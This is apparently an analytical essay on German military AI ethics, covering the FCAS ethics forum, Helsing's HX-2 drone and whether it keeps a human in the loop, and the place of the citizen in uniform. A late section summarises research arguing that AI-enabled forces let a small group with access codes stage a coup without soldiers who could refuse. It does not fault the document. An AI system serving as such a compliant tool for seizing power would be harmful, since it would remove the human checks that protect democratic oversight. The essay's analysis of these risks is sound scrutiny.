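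In April 2021 the forum presented an Airbus paper that applied a European Union checklist for trustworthy AI to eight possible uses of AI in FCAS (FCAS Forum, *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS*, 2021). That month the group also decided to build an "Ethical AI Demonstrator" (Koch and Grohs, *"Ethics-by-design" für FCAS*, 2023). Wolfgang Koch is chief scientist at Fraunhofer FKIE, and Thomas Grohs was chief engineer for FCAS at Airbus. Koch's moral case for superior technology also guided this work. Airbus hired Koch's institute and the company DMI Solutions to build the demonstrator with former fighter pilots (Fraunhofer FKIE, *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*). The aim was to prepare for the later certification and ethical approval of FCAS.

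*Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* (Koch, 2022) describes a planned demonstrator in which the user operates the sensors of a drone that flies ahead of other aircraft to search for enemy air-defence vehicles. The user does this with and without AI so that the two can be compared. The AI marks each object and shows its type and the degree of certainty. The user can then open a dialogue with a magnified picture of the object, in which the features the program recognised are highlighted. The dialogue also shows which sensor was decisive, provides further data and checks the rules of engagement as far as software can.

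This is a much better basis for judgment than the Smart Gepard's screen, because the user can examine something other than a label. But Koch makes the dialogue optional, so a user in a hurry can skip it.

Oßwald, Bartolosch and colleagues (2023) report in *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* that they implemented a simulation of detecting, recognising and identifying targets, which explains the AI's results on the screen. The scenario Koch and Grohs presented involves the SA-22, a Russian air-defence system with missiles and guns mounted on a truck. Its crew can hide the weapons under a tarpaulin, and many civilian trucks and trucks of the user's own army look similar. The United Arab Emirates mounts the system on German trucks. An SA-22 can fire four to six seconds after acquiring a target, so a user who studies it for long may lose the drone.

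The group discussed a first version of the simulator in October 2022 and a second in March 2023. Koch and Grohs list several lessons, including that AI is too complex to understand fully, that an enemy can deceive it, and that the ethical framework depends on the situation. Engineers already knew most of this, and the slides contain no figures on whether the explanations helped users notice errors. The simulator was probably more useful for showing politicians and theologians what a targeting decision looks like.

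According to FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023), participants discussed whether an AI has to understand a legal rule or only has to produce results that comply with it, and what should happen when communication fails. They also heard reasons why IEEE 7000, a standard first conceived for non-military products, might not fully suit FCAS. The minutes do not record those reasons, but one obvious difficulty is that the makers of a fighter cannot consult the enemy the way carmakers can consult the people their cars might injure. Hofstetter and Verbovszky, by contrast, consider the standard fully applicable to defence.

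### After the end of the joint fighter

German chancellor Friedrich Merz and French president Emmanuel Macron gave up the joint fighter in June 2026. Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, attributes the failure to months of dispute over control and specifications. The ethics forum seems to have stopped either meeting or publishing well before that. In May 2026, the newest minutes listed on its home page were from March 2023.

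Its work need not be lost. Cooperation on the combat cloud is to continue, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*, and Koch expected the cloud to fuse the sensor data and manage the weapons. Software in the cloud could propose targets whether or not France and Germany share an aircraft. Koch and Grohs had already suggested connecting their demonstrator with a combat cloud demonstrator so that the German air force could try out both.

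The fighter itself is a harder case. Presse Augsburg's *Pistorius will Kampfjet-Entscheidung bis Ende März 2027* (2026) reports that Defence Minister Boris Pistorius is considering either the British, Italian and Japanese fighter programme or a new European project led by Airbus. Airbus could apply the forum's ideas directly in its own project. Germany would join the other programme late, and Pistorius already fears that its entry would cause delays that the partners would hardly accept. Value-based engineering depends on stating requirements at the start, so Germany should state its own before it signs.

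Pistorius also said in November that the partners had at first paid too much attention to the "ideological superstructure" of FCAS and too little to organisation and contracts. He may not have meant the ethics forum, but the remark applies to it too, because a manufacturer is not obliged to build in guard rails that never become part of a contract.

### Conscience as a departure from rules

Major Pfaff refused, on grounds of conscience, to do work that his superiors considered proper. Nobody could have written his case into a specification beforehand, because conscience matters most where the existing rules are wrong or missing. Critics can therefore object that ethical requirements only add to the rules a machine obeys.

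The method's supporters concede most of this. Koch argues that responsibility includes the willingness to act well when rules are missing or contradict each other, so no set of rules can replace it. Hofstetter and Verbovszky also deny that an AI can act morally. They add that law leaves people free to break it, whereas a machine that enforces a rule coerces them. The title of their study, in which AI "learns" Innere Führung, overstates what they claim.

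Engineers cannot even program all of the law. Drawing on the lawyer Tassilo Singer, Koch explains that proportionality, which requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, is hard to translate into an algorithm. The duty to distinguish civilians from combatants is easier to program, because engineers can forbid automatic attacks when the probability that the target is a combatant falls below a set threshold. But Koch warns that such a threshold might imply that two dead civilians in a hundred attacks are acceptable.

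Design can protect the conditions for human judgment without imitating that judgment. A machine does not need a conscience to show the original video before its own label, or to make rejecting a target as easy as approving it. Major General Michael Färber takes a similar view in his contribution to Färber, Singer and colleagues' *Künstlich-intelligente Maschinen* (2022). He wants software to give commanders recommendations based on criteria they can understand, and weapons to have fixed conditions for breaking off an attack.

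Design could also help a soldier who, like Pfaff, objects on grounds of conscience, but does so in combat, when the crew has no time to find a replacement. The system could let the operator pass a single target or an autonomous setting to a second operator with one command, without explaining why, so that the objector can step back while the defence continues. Engineers can test this function like any other, but it works only if a second trained operator is on duty.

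### Who chooses the values

Hofstetter and Verbovszky want the ranking of values to take account of the manufacturer's mission and "justified economic interests". They interviewed officers but no sergeants or civilians. People in a village near the front count as affected by the weapon, yet they are unlikely to be invited to the workshop. One interviewee said that only the effect mattered to him in the end. A customer who agreed could rank effect first and still claim to have followed the standard.

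Hofstetter and Verbovszky answer with the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that values exist independently of what anyone thinks of them. This does not help much, because even if Scheler was right, the ten officers disagreed about what the values are, and somebody still has to decide which ones go on the list.

A more practical answer is that engineers choose values anyway. An engineer who puts a countdown on a screen instead of a second camera image has ranked speed above certainty, usually without discussing it. The method at least records the choice. If the tables show that a lawyer asked for the second image and the manufacturer refused because of the cost, members of parliament can ask whether the saving was worth it, as long as they are allowed to see the tables.

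The forum came closer to public scrutiny than the officer interviews, because it admitted outsiders and published minutes. One thesis at its March 2023 meeting was that politics and ethics should define which decisions an AI may make at all. For the Bundeswehr, this would mean that the ministry sets the requirements that follow from the Basic Law and the law of war, and manufacturers rank only the remaining ones. The ministry could also pay experienced aid workers or lawyers to speak for civilians.

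### Requirements under the pressure of war

Suppose a second sensor must confirm each target, which takes twenty seconds, and enemy howitzers are shelling the brigade. A commander will want to switch the confirmation off, and in software this may take only a moment.

Koch anticipates part of the problem and proposes a safeguard. If anyone tampers with the controls, it blocks all automated use of weapons until somebody unlocks the system with a special key. This stops a hacker or an impatient crew, but not the commander or ministry official who holds the key. Koch also wants thresholds that can be adjusted for particular missions, and the ministry expects normative preferences to change in a crisis. A strict lock is dangerous too, because a frigate's computer might misclassify battle damage as tampering and disarm the ship during a missile attack.

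The solution is to lock only the functions that nobody needs to change in a fight. Commanders have good reasons to adjust areas, times and probability thresholds, but hardly any to remove the record, the abort command or access to the original images. Engineers can build these last three in so deeply that removing them requires a new software version, and the ministry already requires a new conformity check after a substantial change. The system could require two people in different chains of command to approve any change to a threshold. It could then store their names and restore the old value after twelve hours.

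The stored names then show who is accountable for a lowered threshold. A government that wanted weapons without an abort command could still have them built, but it would need programmers to write the new version, testers to approve it and soldiers to load it, and any of them could refuse.

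## What Helsing and other German defence firms claim about human control

A programmer asked to write software for a weapon without an abort command would probably work for a private company. The best-known German company in this field is Helsing, founded in 2021 by Gundbert Scherf, Torsten Reil and Niklas Köhler. Investors have valued it at about 12 billion euros. It makes the HX-2, a loitering munition that weighs 12 kilograms and flies up to 100 kilometres, and Altra, software that connects drones, artillery and reconnaissance. Its German rivals in loitering munitions are the start-up Stark, which makes the Virtus, and Rheinmetall, which makes the FV-014. Tytan Technologies builds drones that intercept other drones, and ARX Robotics builds a small tracked robot that can carry weapons.

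Between them, these firms make four claims about human control: a person releases each strike, a person sets the limits of the mission, the firm sells only to acceptable customers, and the firm examines its own ethics. Helsing makes all four and has said more in public than the other firms.

### A person releases each strike

"We do not build autonomous killer machines", Scherf told *Der Spiegel*, according to osna.fm's *Kamikaze Drone Maker Helsing Calls for Europe to Arm NATO's Eastern Flank*. He said AI only automates reconnaissance, so soldiers spend less time going through images and have more time to decide. That fairly describes analysis software, but the HX-2's software also flies the drone during an attack.

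Helsing is less definite in its product description, *HX-2*, where it promises that a human operator stays "in or on the loop for all critical decisions". That wording covers both a weapon that waits for approval and one that a person can only stop. Navy Leaders' *Helsing Launches HX-2 Strike Drone From Littoral Boat For First Time* gives a stricter version, with the operator in the loop for all strike decisions.

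According to Resilience Media's *How Helsing Sees the World* (2025), Simon Brünjes, a former German soldier who heads Helsing's land business, said at the company's first press day in July 2025 that a human has to sign off each attack. He said Helsing could technically remove the human but had decided against it on moral grounds. He had seen targets near the Ukrainian front close to kindergartens and civilian traffic. But he said a full-scale war with Russia or China would be a different question, because a side that could not match an unscrupulous enemy might lose.

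Brünjes's candid answer makes the sign-off a policy for present circumstances rather than a fixed property of the weapon. For now, Helsing promises more human control than the Bundeswehr requires, since K-9000/102 allows some attacks without human interaction. If the company dropped that policy in a war, the ministry's concept would not necessarily prevent it.

Tytan describes a similar approval step in Sonnewald's *Der Krieg der Zukunft*. The soldier launches the interceptor and, at the end, approves the target that the AI proposes. Balázs Nagy, the firm's head, wants to make the decision easier but says that the person must be able to check and make it. A mistaken approval would usually do less harm than with the HX-2, because the target is normally an unmanned aircraft, but it could still destroy a friendly drone or drop wreckage on a street.

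Marc Wietfeld, the founder of ARX and also a former Bundeswehr soldier, told Sonnewald that more autonomy and networking would protect the army's own troops better. In the interview *We Must Not Tie Our Own Hands*, Schindlbeck (2026) refers to Wietfeld's account of how mandatory kill switches had made drones vulnerable in Ukraine. Patrick Glauner, a professor who runs an AI consultancy, agrees with Wietfeld there, saying that the system becomes useless if the enemy can exploit the switch. This is a good objection to badly secured radio commands, but a weaker one to encrypted commands. A time limit or a boundary stored in the drone needs no radio at all.

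Public statements by Stark and Rheinmetall about what an operator decides are harder to find. Stark says a Bundeswehr swarm trial aims to significantly reduce the time between detection and engagement, but this does not explain what the operator decides. Rheinmetall's Bussmann says whoever decides to use an AI system is responsible for the whole process, but does not promise that a person will authorise every shot.

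Helsing's work on air combat raises the same question at higher speed. At the press day, two retired fighter pilots in simulators fought jets flown by the company's AI. When one pilot fired at an AI jet, it turned away at the last second and then shot him down. Stephanie Lingemann, who heads the air business, said that only an AI could have calculated that turn, and that an AI pilot can train for a million flight hours in 72 hours. The encyclopedia article *Helsing (company)* reports that in May and June 2025 Helsing and Saab also let the AI agent Centaur fly a real Gripen E fighter against a piloted one, but it was not clear which was better. Lingemann's example is a good reason to let software fly the jet, but releasing a missile is a separate act, which a pilot in another aircraft could still perform if the link held.

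To confirm the claim that a person releases each strike, an outsider could cut a drone's link to its operator before anyone has approved a target and check that the drone does not attack. The outsider would also need a log of who approved which image, and when.

### One HX-2 attack under jamming

Suppose an officer sends an HX-2 against the howitzer in the wood, 55 kilometres away. UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* reproduces a briefing in which Köhler describes the procedure. The drone receives a target report from any source, with coordinates and a description. The operator gives the launch command, and the drone flies to the area and looks for the target. Once the operator confirms that it has found the right target, the drone attacks autonomously.

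Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK* explains that the drone can navigate without satellite signals by comparing images from a downward-facing camera with a stored map. At its top speed of 220 kilometres an hour, the flight takes at least fifteen minutes, long enough for the howitzer to leave and a farmer to enter the area. The officer's decision to launch may be out of date when the drone arrives, which is why the confirmation matters so much.

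Jamming can cut the link at any point, and the human decision behind the attack depends on when this happens.

| When the link fails | What a person has decided by then | What the HX-2 does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the operator has confirmed a target | To attack a howitzer reported near these coordinates | Breaks off and returns to where it last had contact, according to Brünjes |
| After the confirmation | To attack this particular vehicle | Tracks the vehicle and hits it without a link |
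| During an attack that smoke has interrupted (a possible future function) | To attack this vehicle, as it looked some time ago | Waits until the smoke has cleared and attacks again |

Journalists at the same press day heard both that the HX-2 aborts when it loses contact and that it can hit its target when the link drops. The most sensible reading is that the drone aborts if it loses contact before the confirmation, and that automatic tracking takes over if it loses contact afterwards.

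Helsing goes further in its product description, saying that the HX-2 can "search for, re-identify and engage targets even without a signal". A person still chose the target if the operator has already confirmed the howitzer and the drone merely has to find it again. But if the drone may search for and attack a target without confirmation, the only human decision was to launch it. Nobody could be on the loop either, because supervising a drone requires a link to it.

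A confirmed target can become the wrong one before the drone hits it. According to Köhler, the last three seconds of flight determine whether the drone hits, and at top speed it covers about 180 metres in that time. Little can change in three seconds, but if the operator confirms the howitzer from five kilometres away and the link then fails, the drone flies on for at least 80 seconds, and medics may reach the gun before it hits. Neither Köhler nor Brünjes gave a maximum distance for the confirmation in these accounts.

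This interval would grow if the drone could react to smoke. Köhler suggested that engineers could train it to recognise a smoke screen and either change its angle of approach or attack again once the smoke has lifted. This makes military sense, since the crew would otherwise escape by firing a smoke grenade. But by the time the drone attacks, the crew may have abandoned the vehicle or another vehicle may have taken its place. The operator should therefore have to confirm the target again if the link is working; otherwise, the drone should attack only within a short time after the first confirmation.

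In the ordinary case, then, the operator decides at the confirmation, and jamming in the final seconds changes little. Sauer's comparison with an artillery shell fits this case. But he also told Industriemagazin that loitering munitions select and engage targets by themselves, and named the HX-2 and the Virtus as examples that Germany is buying. That description fits Köhler's procedure only without the confirmation, so he is describing what the technology can do rather than how Helsing says soldiers use it.

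### A person sets the limits of the mission

A firm can still claim that people set the limits even if a person does not approve each target. Glauner openly defends this position, arguing that people must define the targets and assess the law, but that the system must then act on its own because it would be unusable under jamming if it always needed a human in the loop.

When Helsing (2024) presented the HX-2, it also announced that a single operator could control several of the drones as a swarm. If ten drones find ten vehicles within the same minute, that operator has six seconds to confirm each target. Helsing and ARX want to link their drones and ground robots through shared software, and firms at the technology day in Erding promised to cut the time from detection to attack from hours to a few minutes. Operators can still formally approve each attack under these conditions, but the real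 human decision happens earlier, when people choose the area and type of target.

The types of target then matter a great deal. Helsing lists artillery, armoured and "other military targets" for the HX-2, and the last category could include almost anything an army wants to destroy. Fiorenza reports in *Ukraine conflict* that, according to Brünjes, Ukraine would not use the drone's automatic target recognition at all, to avoid hitting civilian sites such as kindergartens. The Ukrainian army has more reason than most to want every advantage, yet it apparently did not trust this function near its own civilians. Customers therefore decide how much of the drone's autonomy to use, and Helsing's description does not determine how an army will control it.

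Buyers could check the claim by asking for a list of the target classes the software recognises, with error rates for each in woods, snow and towns. They should also test whether the drone stays within its boundary and time limit after the link fails.

Such a check is valid only for the software version tested. Helsing advertises over-the-air updates so that the HX-2 can adapt to new threats, and Brünjes counted "self-learning" among its abilities. If he meant that engineers retrain the software with data from earlier flights, this is compatible with the ministry's wish to separate learning from operation, but a drone that changed its own behaviour in the field would conflict with it. Sauer puts the time from a new idea to its use in Ukraine at about six weeks, so a test report can be out of date by the time soldiers receive the drone. The Bundeswehr therefore needs to know who can change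 the software, and Helsing should not be able to alter target classes or the confirmation step without the forces' approval.

### The firm sells only to democracies

Helsing's motto is "Protecting our democracies". The company says in its ethics statement, *Dedication To Mission*, that it pays particular attention to which democracies it works with and judges possible customers using quantitative and qualitative guidelines. It says the decision is often straightforward but sometimes requires more information. The founders present defending open societies as a civic duty, and argue that democracies that care about ethics cannot leave developing advanced weapons to others.

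Selling only to democracies restricts who receives the drones but not how they use them. American troops were serving a democracy when they committed the My Lai massacre. Elections also change governments. A company that sold weapons only to democracies could have supplied the German republic in 1932, and Hitler would have had the weapons a year later. Choosing customers does not protect against the criminal orders that Innere Führung prepares soldiers to refuse.

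The restriction still has some value, because a democracy usually has courts, newspapers and a parliament that can expose misuse, and a firm that refuses to sell to dictators loses revenue. To judge how strict Helsing is, outsiders would need its guidelines, examples of countries it has rejected, and its contract terms on resale.

They would also need to know what happens when a customer stops being a democracy. If Helsing can withhold updates, it has some power over a government that turns authoritarian, but it has the same power over Germany. If Germany chose a German firm over Palantir, it would still depend on its supplier, though that supplier would no longer be foreign.

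### The firm reviews its own ethics

Helsing says that all employees may contribute to and criticise its ethical decisions, including those about technology and which countries are acceptable customers. It holds regular ethics workshops and wants its internal processes to be transparent and standardised, so that it can account for its decisions both when it makes them and later. Scherf told Der Spiegel that many employees come from outside the defence industry and want to be able to stand behind their products morally.

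Helsing concedes in its ethics statement that a human's ability to scrutinise AI depends heavily on mental load, fatigue, screen design and how reliable the AI seems. Research on automation bias supports this, so having a human in the loop does not by itself guarantee proper scrutiny. At the trade fair Enforce Tac in early 2026, the company showed a simulator for training HX-2 operators. *Helsing's HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac* (Barone, 2026) reports that company representatives stressed the need for operators to understand the limits of AI as well as its strengths.

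A defence company could plant false targets in a simulator, record how many of them operators confirm when they are tired or controlling a swarm, and publish the results.

A weakness of internal review is that the people who run it also profit from sales. Critical employees can improve a product and may prevent a bad contract, but outsiders can't tell how often this happens. Records of designs Helsing changed or customers it turned down for ethical reasons would be convincing evidence that the review works, especially if someone from outside the company had taken part in it, as in the ethics forum for FCAS.

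### What the trials measured

Most public evidence on these drones concerns whether they hit their targets. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Virtus had missed in all four of its strike attempts in British and German trials. By December General Breuer was citing hit rates above 90 per cent for both the Virtus and the HX-2 in Bundeswehr evaluations, according to DroneXL (2026). Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials* reports that Stark defended its failures as "disciplined experimentation and rapid iteration". Trials are meant to expose failures, and the later results support Stark's defence, although Breuer heads the forces that wanted to buy the drones.

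The HX-2 drone performed well in trials but poorly at the front. ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), a reprint of a Politico report, cites internal German defence ministry information that the drone reached its target in five of 14 deployments in Ukraine, or 36 per cent. Most failures had technical causes, such as unstable video, rather than being due to Russian countermeasures. Bloomberg separately reported that only a quarter of the drones in one unit's tests took off, which its sources blamed on the catapult.

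Helsing (2026) rejected this account. It said that more than six Ukrainian units had asked for the HX-2, that the unit that tested it wanted over 1,000 more, and that hit rates in Germany, Britain and Kenya had been at or close to 100 per cent. The company also told Politico that there had been too few deployments to draw a reliable conclusion. According to Kyiv Post, a spokeswoman for the German ministry said that its leadership had not reviewed or approved the presentation Bloomberg relied on.

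Helsing is right that 14 flights are few. If the flights were independent and took place under similar conditions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 16 to 61 per cent. That range is very wide, but all of it lies far below the rates from the trials, so those drones almost certainly performed worse at the front than in the trials.

Later results are better. In a video by a state-owned outlet, soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade put their success rate at about 80 per cent, according to draftidf.co.il's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*. Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing's HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania* reports that the HX-2 flew 17 sorties in a US Army exercise and scored 15 hits and two near misses. The army's chief technology officer said it found and tracked targets even under jamming. Großwald's *Bundeswehr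 Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the HX-2 also completed the Bundeswehr's trials with live warheads against hard targets. The Virtus had passed in August, and Rheinmetall's FV-014 will be tested later.

None of these figures measures human control. A drone that accurately hits the wrong vehicle still has a perfect hit rate, and targets on a training range have no civilians nearby. But a reliable drone is easier to control than an erratic one, because people can foresee what it will do.

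The technical complaints from Ukraine are more relevant to human control than the percentages. According to Defence24, the HX-2 had a fixed camera without zoom, so operators had to fly the drone dangerously close to a target to identify it, and lost drones as a result. An operator could confirm a target from a poor picture or risk losing the drone to get a better picture. A confirmation step existed, but the equipment made careless confirmation more likely. Officials and company representatives replied that the data came from an earlier configuration and that quick upgrades would improve performance.

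UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* reports that jamming near the front also disrupted the link between drone and operator, and that the drones tested there lacked some planned AI functions. Those flights therefore cannot show how the complete weapon behaves when the link fails. The American exercise shows that tracking under jamming can work, but the published results do not include how often an operator had confirmed the target first. The Bundeswehr could test the complete weapon on a range within a few days by cutting the link before and after the operator confirms the target, and by replacing the tank with a similar civilian vehicle in some runs.

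### An approval step and a soldier's position

Helsing mentions neither Innere Führung nor the citizen in uniform in its product description or its ethics statement. It appeals instead to democracy and to a human in or on the loop, which is understandable for a company that also sells to Britain and Ukraine. By contrast, the member of parliament Grübel and his co-author Müller start from the citizen in uniform when they write about military AI, and want the Bundeswehr to reconcile the technology with the values of Innere Führung.

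Industry has at least one exception, Hofstetter of 21strategies, who built her study of value-based engineering around the doctrine. Bussmann comes close to it when he says that AI has no conscience.

A Ukrainian sergeant, a British gunner and a German one can all press the same button to confirm a target for the HX-2. Only the German does so under Innere Führung, with a duty to refuse criminal orders, protection of conscience and the right to complain to parliament's commissioner. Britain and Ukraine have their own rules. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise a human in the loop even if the army using the HX-2 shot soldiers for refusing.

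A firm's employees cannot take the soldier's place either. They can object at a workshop or resign, which may greatly affect the weapon's design. But they do not see the howitzer or the medics beside it, and nobody has ordered them to attack.

A firm can still determine whether a soldier's right to refuse is of any practical use, because an operator who sees only a label and a countdown has little idea when to refuse.

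If a full-scale war led Helsing to answer Brünjes's "different question" in favour of letting the machine decide, the company could use an update to remove the confirmation step from every drone it can reach. A German operator would still have to judge the order to launch, but could do so only if someone had explained what the update changed.

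## The citizen in uniform when forces need fewer soldiers

An update that removes the confirmation step from a loitering munition also removes the need for a person to perform it. Many such changes together could let an army fight with far fewer soldiers. Vice Admiral Joachim Rühle, then deputy chief of the German armed forces, raised the issue early. With autonomous systems and almost limitless networking on their way, he urged planners in *The Citizen in Uniform, Now and in the Future* (Rühle, 2018) not to lose sight of "the future place of the citizen in uniform".

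Rühle was mainly concerned with the judgment and conscience of military leaders. The ideal of the citizen in uniform also serves democracy in three ways. It ties the army to society through the people who serve, it makes an unlawful government depend on people who can refuse its orders, and it gives citizens a reason to feel responsible for force used in their name.

### The link through people who serve

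Soldiers with civilian families and friends bring society's opinions into the barracks and take knowledge of the army home. As software takes over tasks, fewer soldiers may be left to make these connections. A force built like the drone battalion in the army's 2019 story would consist largely of officers and specialists whom most citizens never meet.

In *Eine gesellschaftliche Verantwortung für den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz?*, the member of parliament Güler describes how conscription used to link the Bundeswehr to society. In some years of the 1990s, it brought in more than 150,000 young men. They met men from every social background, mostly remembered their service fondly and talked about it at home, so almost every German knew someone who had served. Germany suspended conscription in 2011, and when Güler wrote, about 15,000 soldiers were joining each year.

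The largest break in the link between the army and society therefore came from a political decision unrelated to AI. Conscription had also never connected the army with everyone, because it applied only to men. In 2022 women still made up only 13.21 per cent of soldiers, and Högl counts three women and more than 200 men among the generals.

Germany is now enlarging its forces again and has a new military service law. The public supports a larger force, according to surveys by the Bundeswehr's centre for military history and social sciences. The share of Germans who wanted more soldiers rose from 39 per cent in 2021 to 58 per cent in 2022, after Russia's attack on Ukraine. It was 56 per cent in 2023 and 58 per cent in 2024. *Innere Führung in der Zeitenwende* (Wöhrle-Chon, 2025) documents the conference where the sociologist Gerhard Kümmel presented these results.

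An army can automate and grow at the same time because machines replace soldiers more in some tasks than in others. Bodemann, by then a lieutenant general, told the conference about the Operationsplan Deutschland, the military part of a national defence plan. In a crisis, allied troops would cross Germany to reach NATO's eastern flank. They would need fuel, ammunition and protection against attacks on infrastructure. Drones can help guard a bridge, but this work still requires many people.

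The link between the army and society depends on how many people pass through the army, so more soldiers do not automatically make it stronger. A force of 100,000 whose soldiers stay for twenty years on average takes in about 5,000 people a year. If they stay for four years, it takes in 25,000. Automation may favour long careers, since someone who has learned to run a swarm is expensive to replace, while a military service law can bring in people who stay only briefly. But if the short-term soldiers do guard duty while career specialists run the targeting software, the short-term soldiers will go home knowing little about how the army chooses its targets.

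### The December 2024 conference

The centre and the Zentrum Innere Führung held the conference in Potsdam on 3 and 4 December 2024 to ask whether the doctrine was still relevant. The conference concluded that it was. According to Wöhrle-Chon's report, participants saw no contradiction between Innere Führung and *Kriegstüchtigkeit*, the fitness for war that Defence Minister Pistorius has demanded since 2023. They called the doctrine an indispensable compass. The organisers added that the army should continue to see soldiers first as citizens in uniform, not in terms of their fighting skills.

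Participants also said that Innere Führung alone could not make an army fit for war, and asked whether it had enough influence on everyday service. The report recommends reviewing the doctrine and making it "more fit for war", and it calls for instructions on the ethical limits of realistic combat training.

Kümmel used history to show that *Kriegstüchtigkeit*, or fitness for war, is compatible in principle with Innere Führung. In June 1954 Baudissin himself told a Bundestag committee that soldiers had to help prevent war through the highest degree of defensive *Kriegstüchtigkeit*. This does not show that today's leaders combine the two ideas, and Kümmel thought the minister, Pistorius, owed the public a clear statement. He cited a Google search that found many pages linking Pistorius with fitness for war and only a few linking him with Innere Führung. The search is a crude measure, since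 journalists choose what to report, but it probably reflects what most Germans have heard.

One participant observed that people increasingly accept as true whatever suits their convictions, and that populists exploit this. He asked whether the citizen in uniform was still a suitable model under these conditions. The report does not answer him. The question is serious because soldiers share their fellow citizens' errors, and a soldier who believes a conspiracy theory may refuse a lawful order with a clear conscience.

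The political scientist Elmar Wiesendahl rejects the main conclusion. He distinguishes an Athenian and a Spartan school of thought about Innere Führung. The Athenian school sees the soldier as a citizen who takes up arms when necessary, and the army as a reflection of society's pluralism. The Spartan school builds the army around combat and expects society to support it. Wiesendahl argues that the Bundeswehr's leaders adopted the Spartan view in 2023, when new defence policy guidelines called for a change of mentality that would spread from the forces into society. He thinks this reverses integration, because society now has to adapt to the army. He expects civilians to refuse and the Bundeswehr to become isolated.

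The surveys do not show such isolation so far, although respondents who want more soldiers may not want to become soldiers themselves. Wiesendahl's argument still matters for a growing army. If the army teaches recruits that they are warriors set apart from civilians, its link with society can weaken even as it doubles in size.

The conference was a poor test of whether the doctrine suits automated warfare. Both organisers belong to the Bundeswehr, and one teaches Innere Führung, so a favourable verdict was likely. The report also does not discuss AI weapons. Its introduction only affirms that soldiers' initiative and responsibility remain central despite enormous technological change.

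### The power to refuse an unlawful government

A government that wants to close parliament by force needs people to drive the vehicles, block the doors and arrest the members, and any of them can refuse, delay or warn the public. In a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that replacing soldiers with machines removes this power to refuse, because those planning a coup then need only the few people who control the machines.

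The more people a coup needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse to join and warn the public. Suppose two people in a hundred would do so, each deciding independently. The chance that at least one person does is about 10 per cent in a group of five and 64 per cent in a group of fifty, and in a group of a thousand it is practically certain. Real soldiers watch one another, so the true figures would differ. Selection probably matters even more than group size, because a plotter can pick five loyal people but hardly a thousand.

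German law relies on people's loyalty. Güler points out that recruits pledge themselves to the Federal Republic of Germany, not to the chancellor or the defence minister. Software has no such loyalty and accepts commands from whoever has the right access codes.

The argument has two limits. Soldiers often do not refuse, as the Wehrmacht showed, and when they do, they may be refusing to defend an elected government. In the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and most of the Reichswehr's leaders declined to fight them. The putsch collapsed within days, mainly because of a general strike and because many civil servants would not carry out the rebels' instructions.

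The other objection is that an army with fewer soldiers has fewer people who could start a coup. Soldiers, unlike machines, have political aims of their own. Wiesendahl recalls a 1969 memorandum in which the head of the German army, Albert Schnez, called for a reform of both "Bundeswehr and society" to make the army fight better. The defence minister, Helmut Schmidt, retired two generals who had helped to write it.

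Neither objection refutes the argument. A check that often fails can still make a government hesitate, and Innere Führung exists partly to make it fail less often. Automation reduces the danger from a large, disloyal officer corps but increases the danger from a small group with the access codes. It also weakens the civilian check that worked in 1920, since strikers facing armed drones have no troops in front of them to win over.

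### Crews, technicians and programmers

The argument about coups applies only partly to the Bundeswehr. Its loitering munitions need people to transport, launch and maintain them, and they cannot arrest a minister or run a ministry. Drones could watch streets and threaten a crowd, but holding a capital would still take many people on the ground.

Even if these people remain, their refusals do not have the same effect.

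| Who refuses | What the refusal stops | What this person usually knows |
|---|---|---|
| A crew member | This launch or this attack | The place and the stated purpose |
| A technician | The supply of working weapons, often only after hours or days | That the weapon has to be ready, but rarely what for |
| A programmer | A new function, before it exists | What the software can do, but not who will later use it against whom |

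A government needs the crew's cooperation for every operation, whereas software keeps working after its programmer has resigned. An army that constantly needs updates does depend on its programmers, but they could not stop a coup that succeeds or fails within four days by withholding updates, because the software would not need one in that time.

The number of soldiers therefore matters less to this check than whether people are present where they can see an operation's purpose. A force could lose most of the check even if it kept thousands of technicians. A few hundred operators could preserve a good part of it, provided they come from different units and can see what they are attacking.

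Parliament's powers also depend on people to carry out its decisions. Güler notes that if the government uses the Bundeswehr inside Germany in an internal emergency, it must end the operation as soon as the Bundestag demands this. Soldiers who hear of the vote can stop by themselves, but a swarm stops only if someone with the right access sends the command. If only the ministry had that access, parliament would have to rely on the office it was trying to stop. Officers in several units should therefore be able to end an operation inside Germany, and their orders should require them to do so when the Bundestag votes for it.

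The Basic Law also requires the budget to show the numerical strength of the forces and the main features of their organisation. Members of parliament could learn a good deal from this about an army whose power depended on its soldiers, but they learn less about a battalion with 20,000 drones. Parliament could ask the ministry to report how many armed unmanned systems the forces have and how many people it takes to use them.

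### Responsibility for force used in society's name

Rühle wrote that soldiers act in the name of society and parliament. When a government sends citizens to kill and perhaps die, other citizens have a strong reason to ask why. If it sends drones instead, none of its soldiers die in the attack, and voters may stop asking. Sauer makes a version of this argument, fearing that killing by algorithm will no longer weigh on society's conscience.

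Evidence from earlier missions suggests that risk to soldiers does not guarantee public attention. Güler reports that in some surveys only 25 per cent of Germans said they had ever heard of NATO's Resolute Support mission in Afghanistan, although the Bundeswehr took part in it for six years. At the Potsdam conference, Major General Ansgar Meyer, who commanded the Zentrum Innere Führung, said that society had followed the missions of the past twenty years with "friendly disinterest" and that only people close to the deployed soldiers had really felt affected.

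This weakens the argument that automation will make citizens indifferent, because many were indifferent before it. But if mainly soldiers' relatives and friends paid attention to Afghanistan, fewer people would pay attention to the deployments of a force with fewer soldiers.

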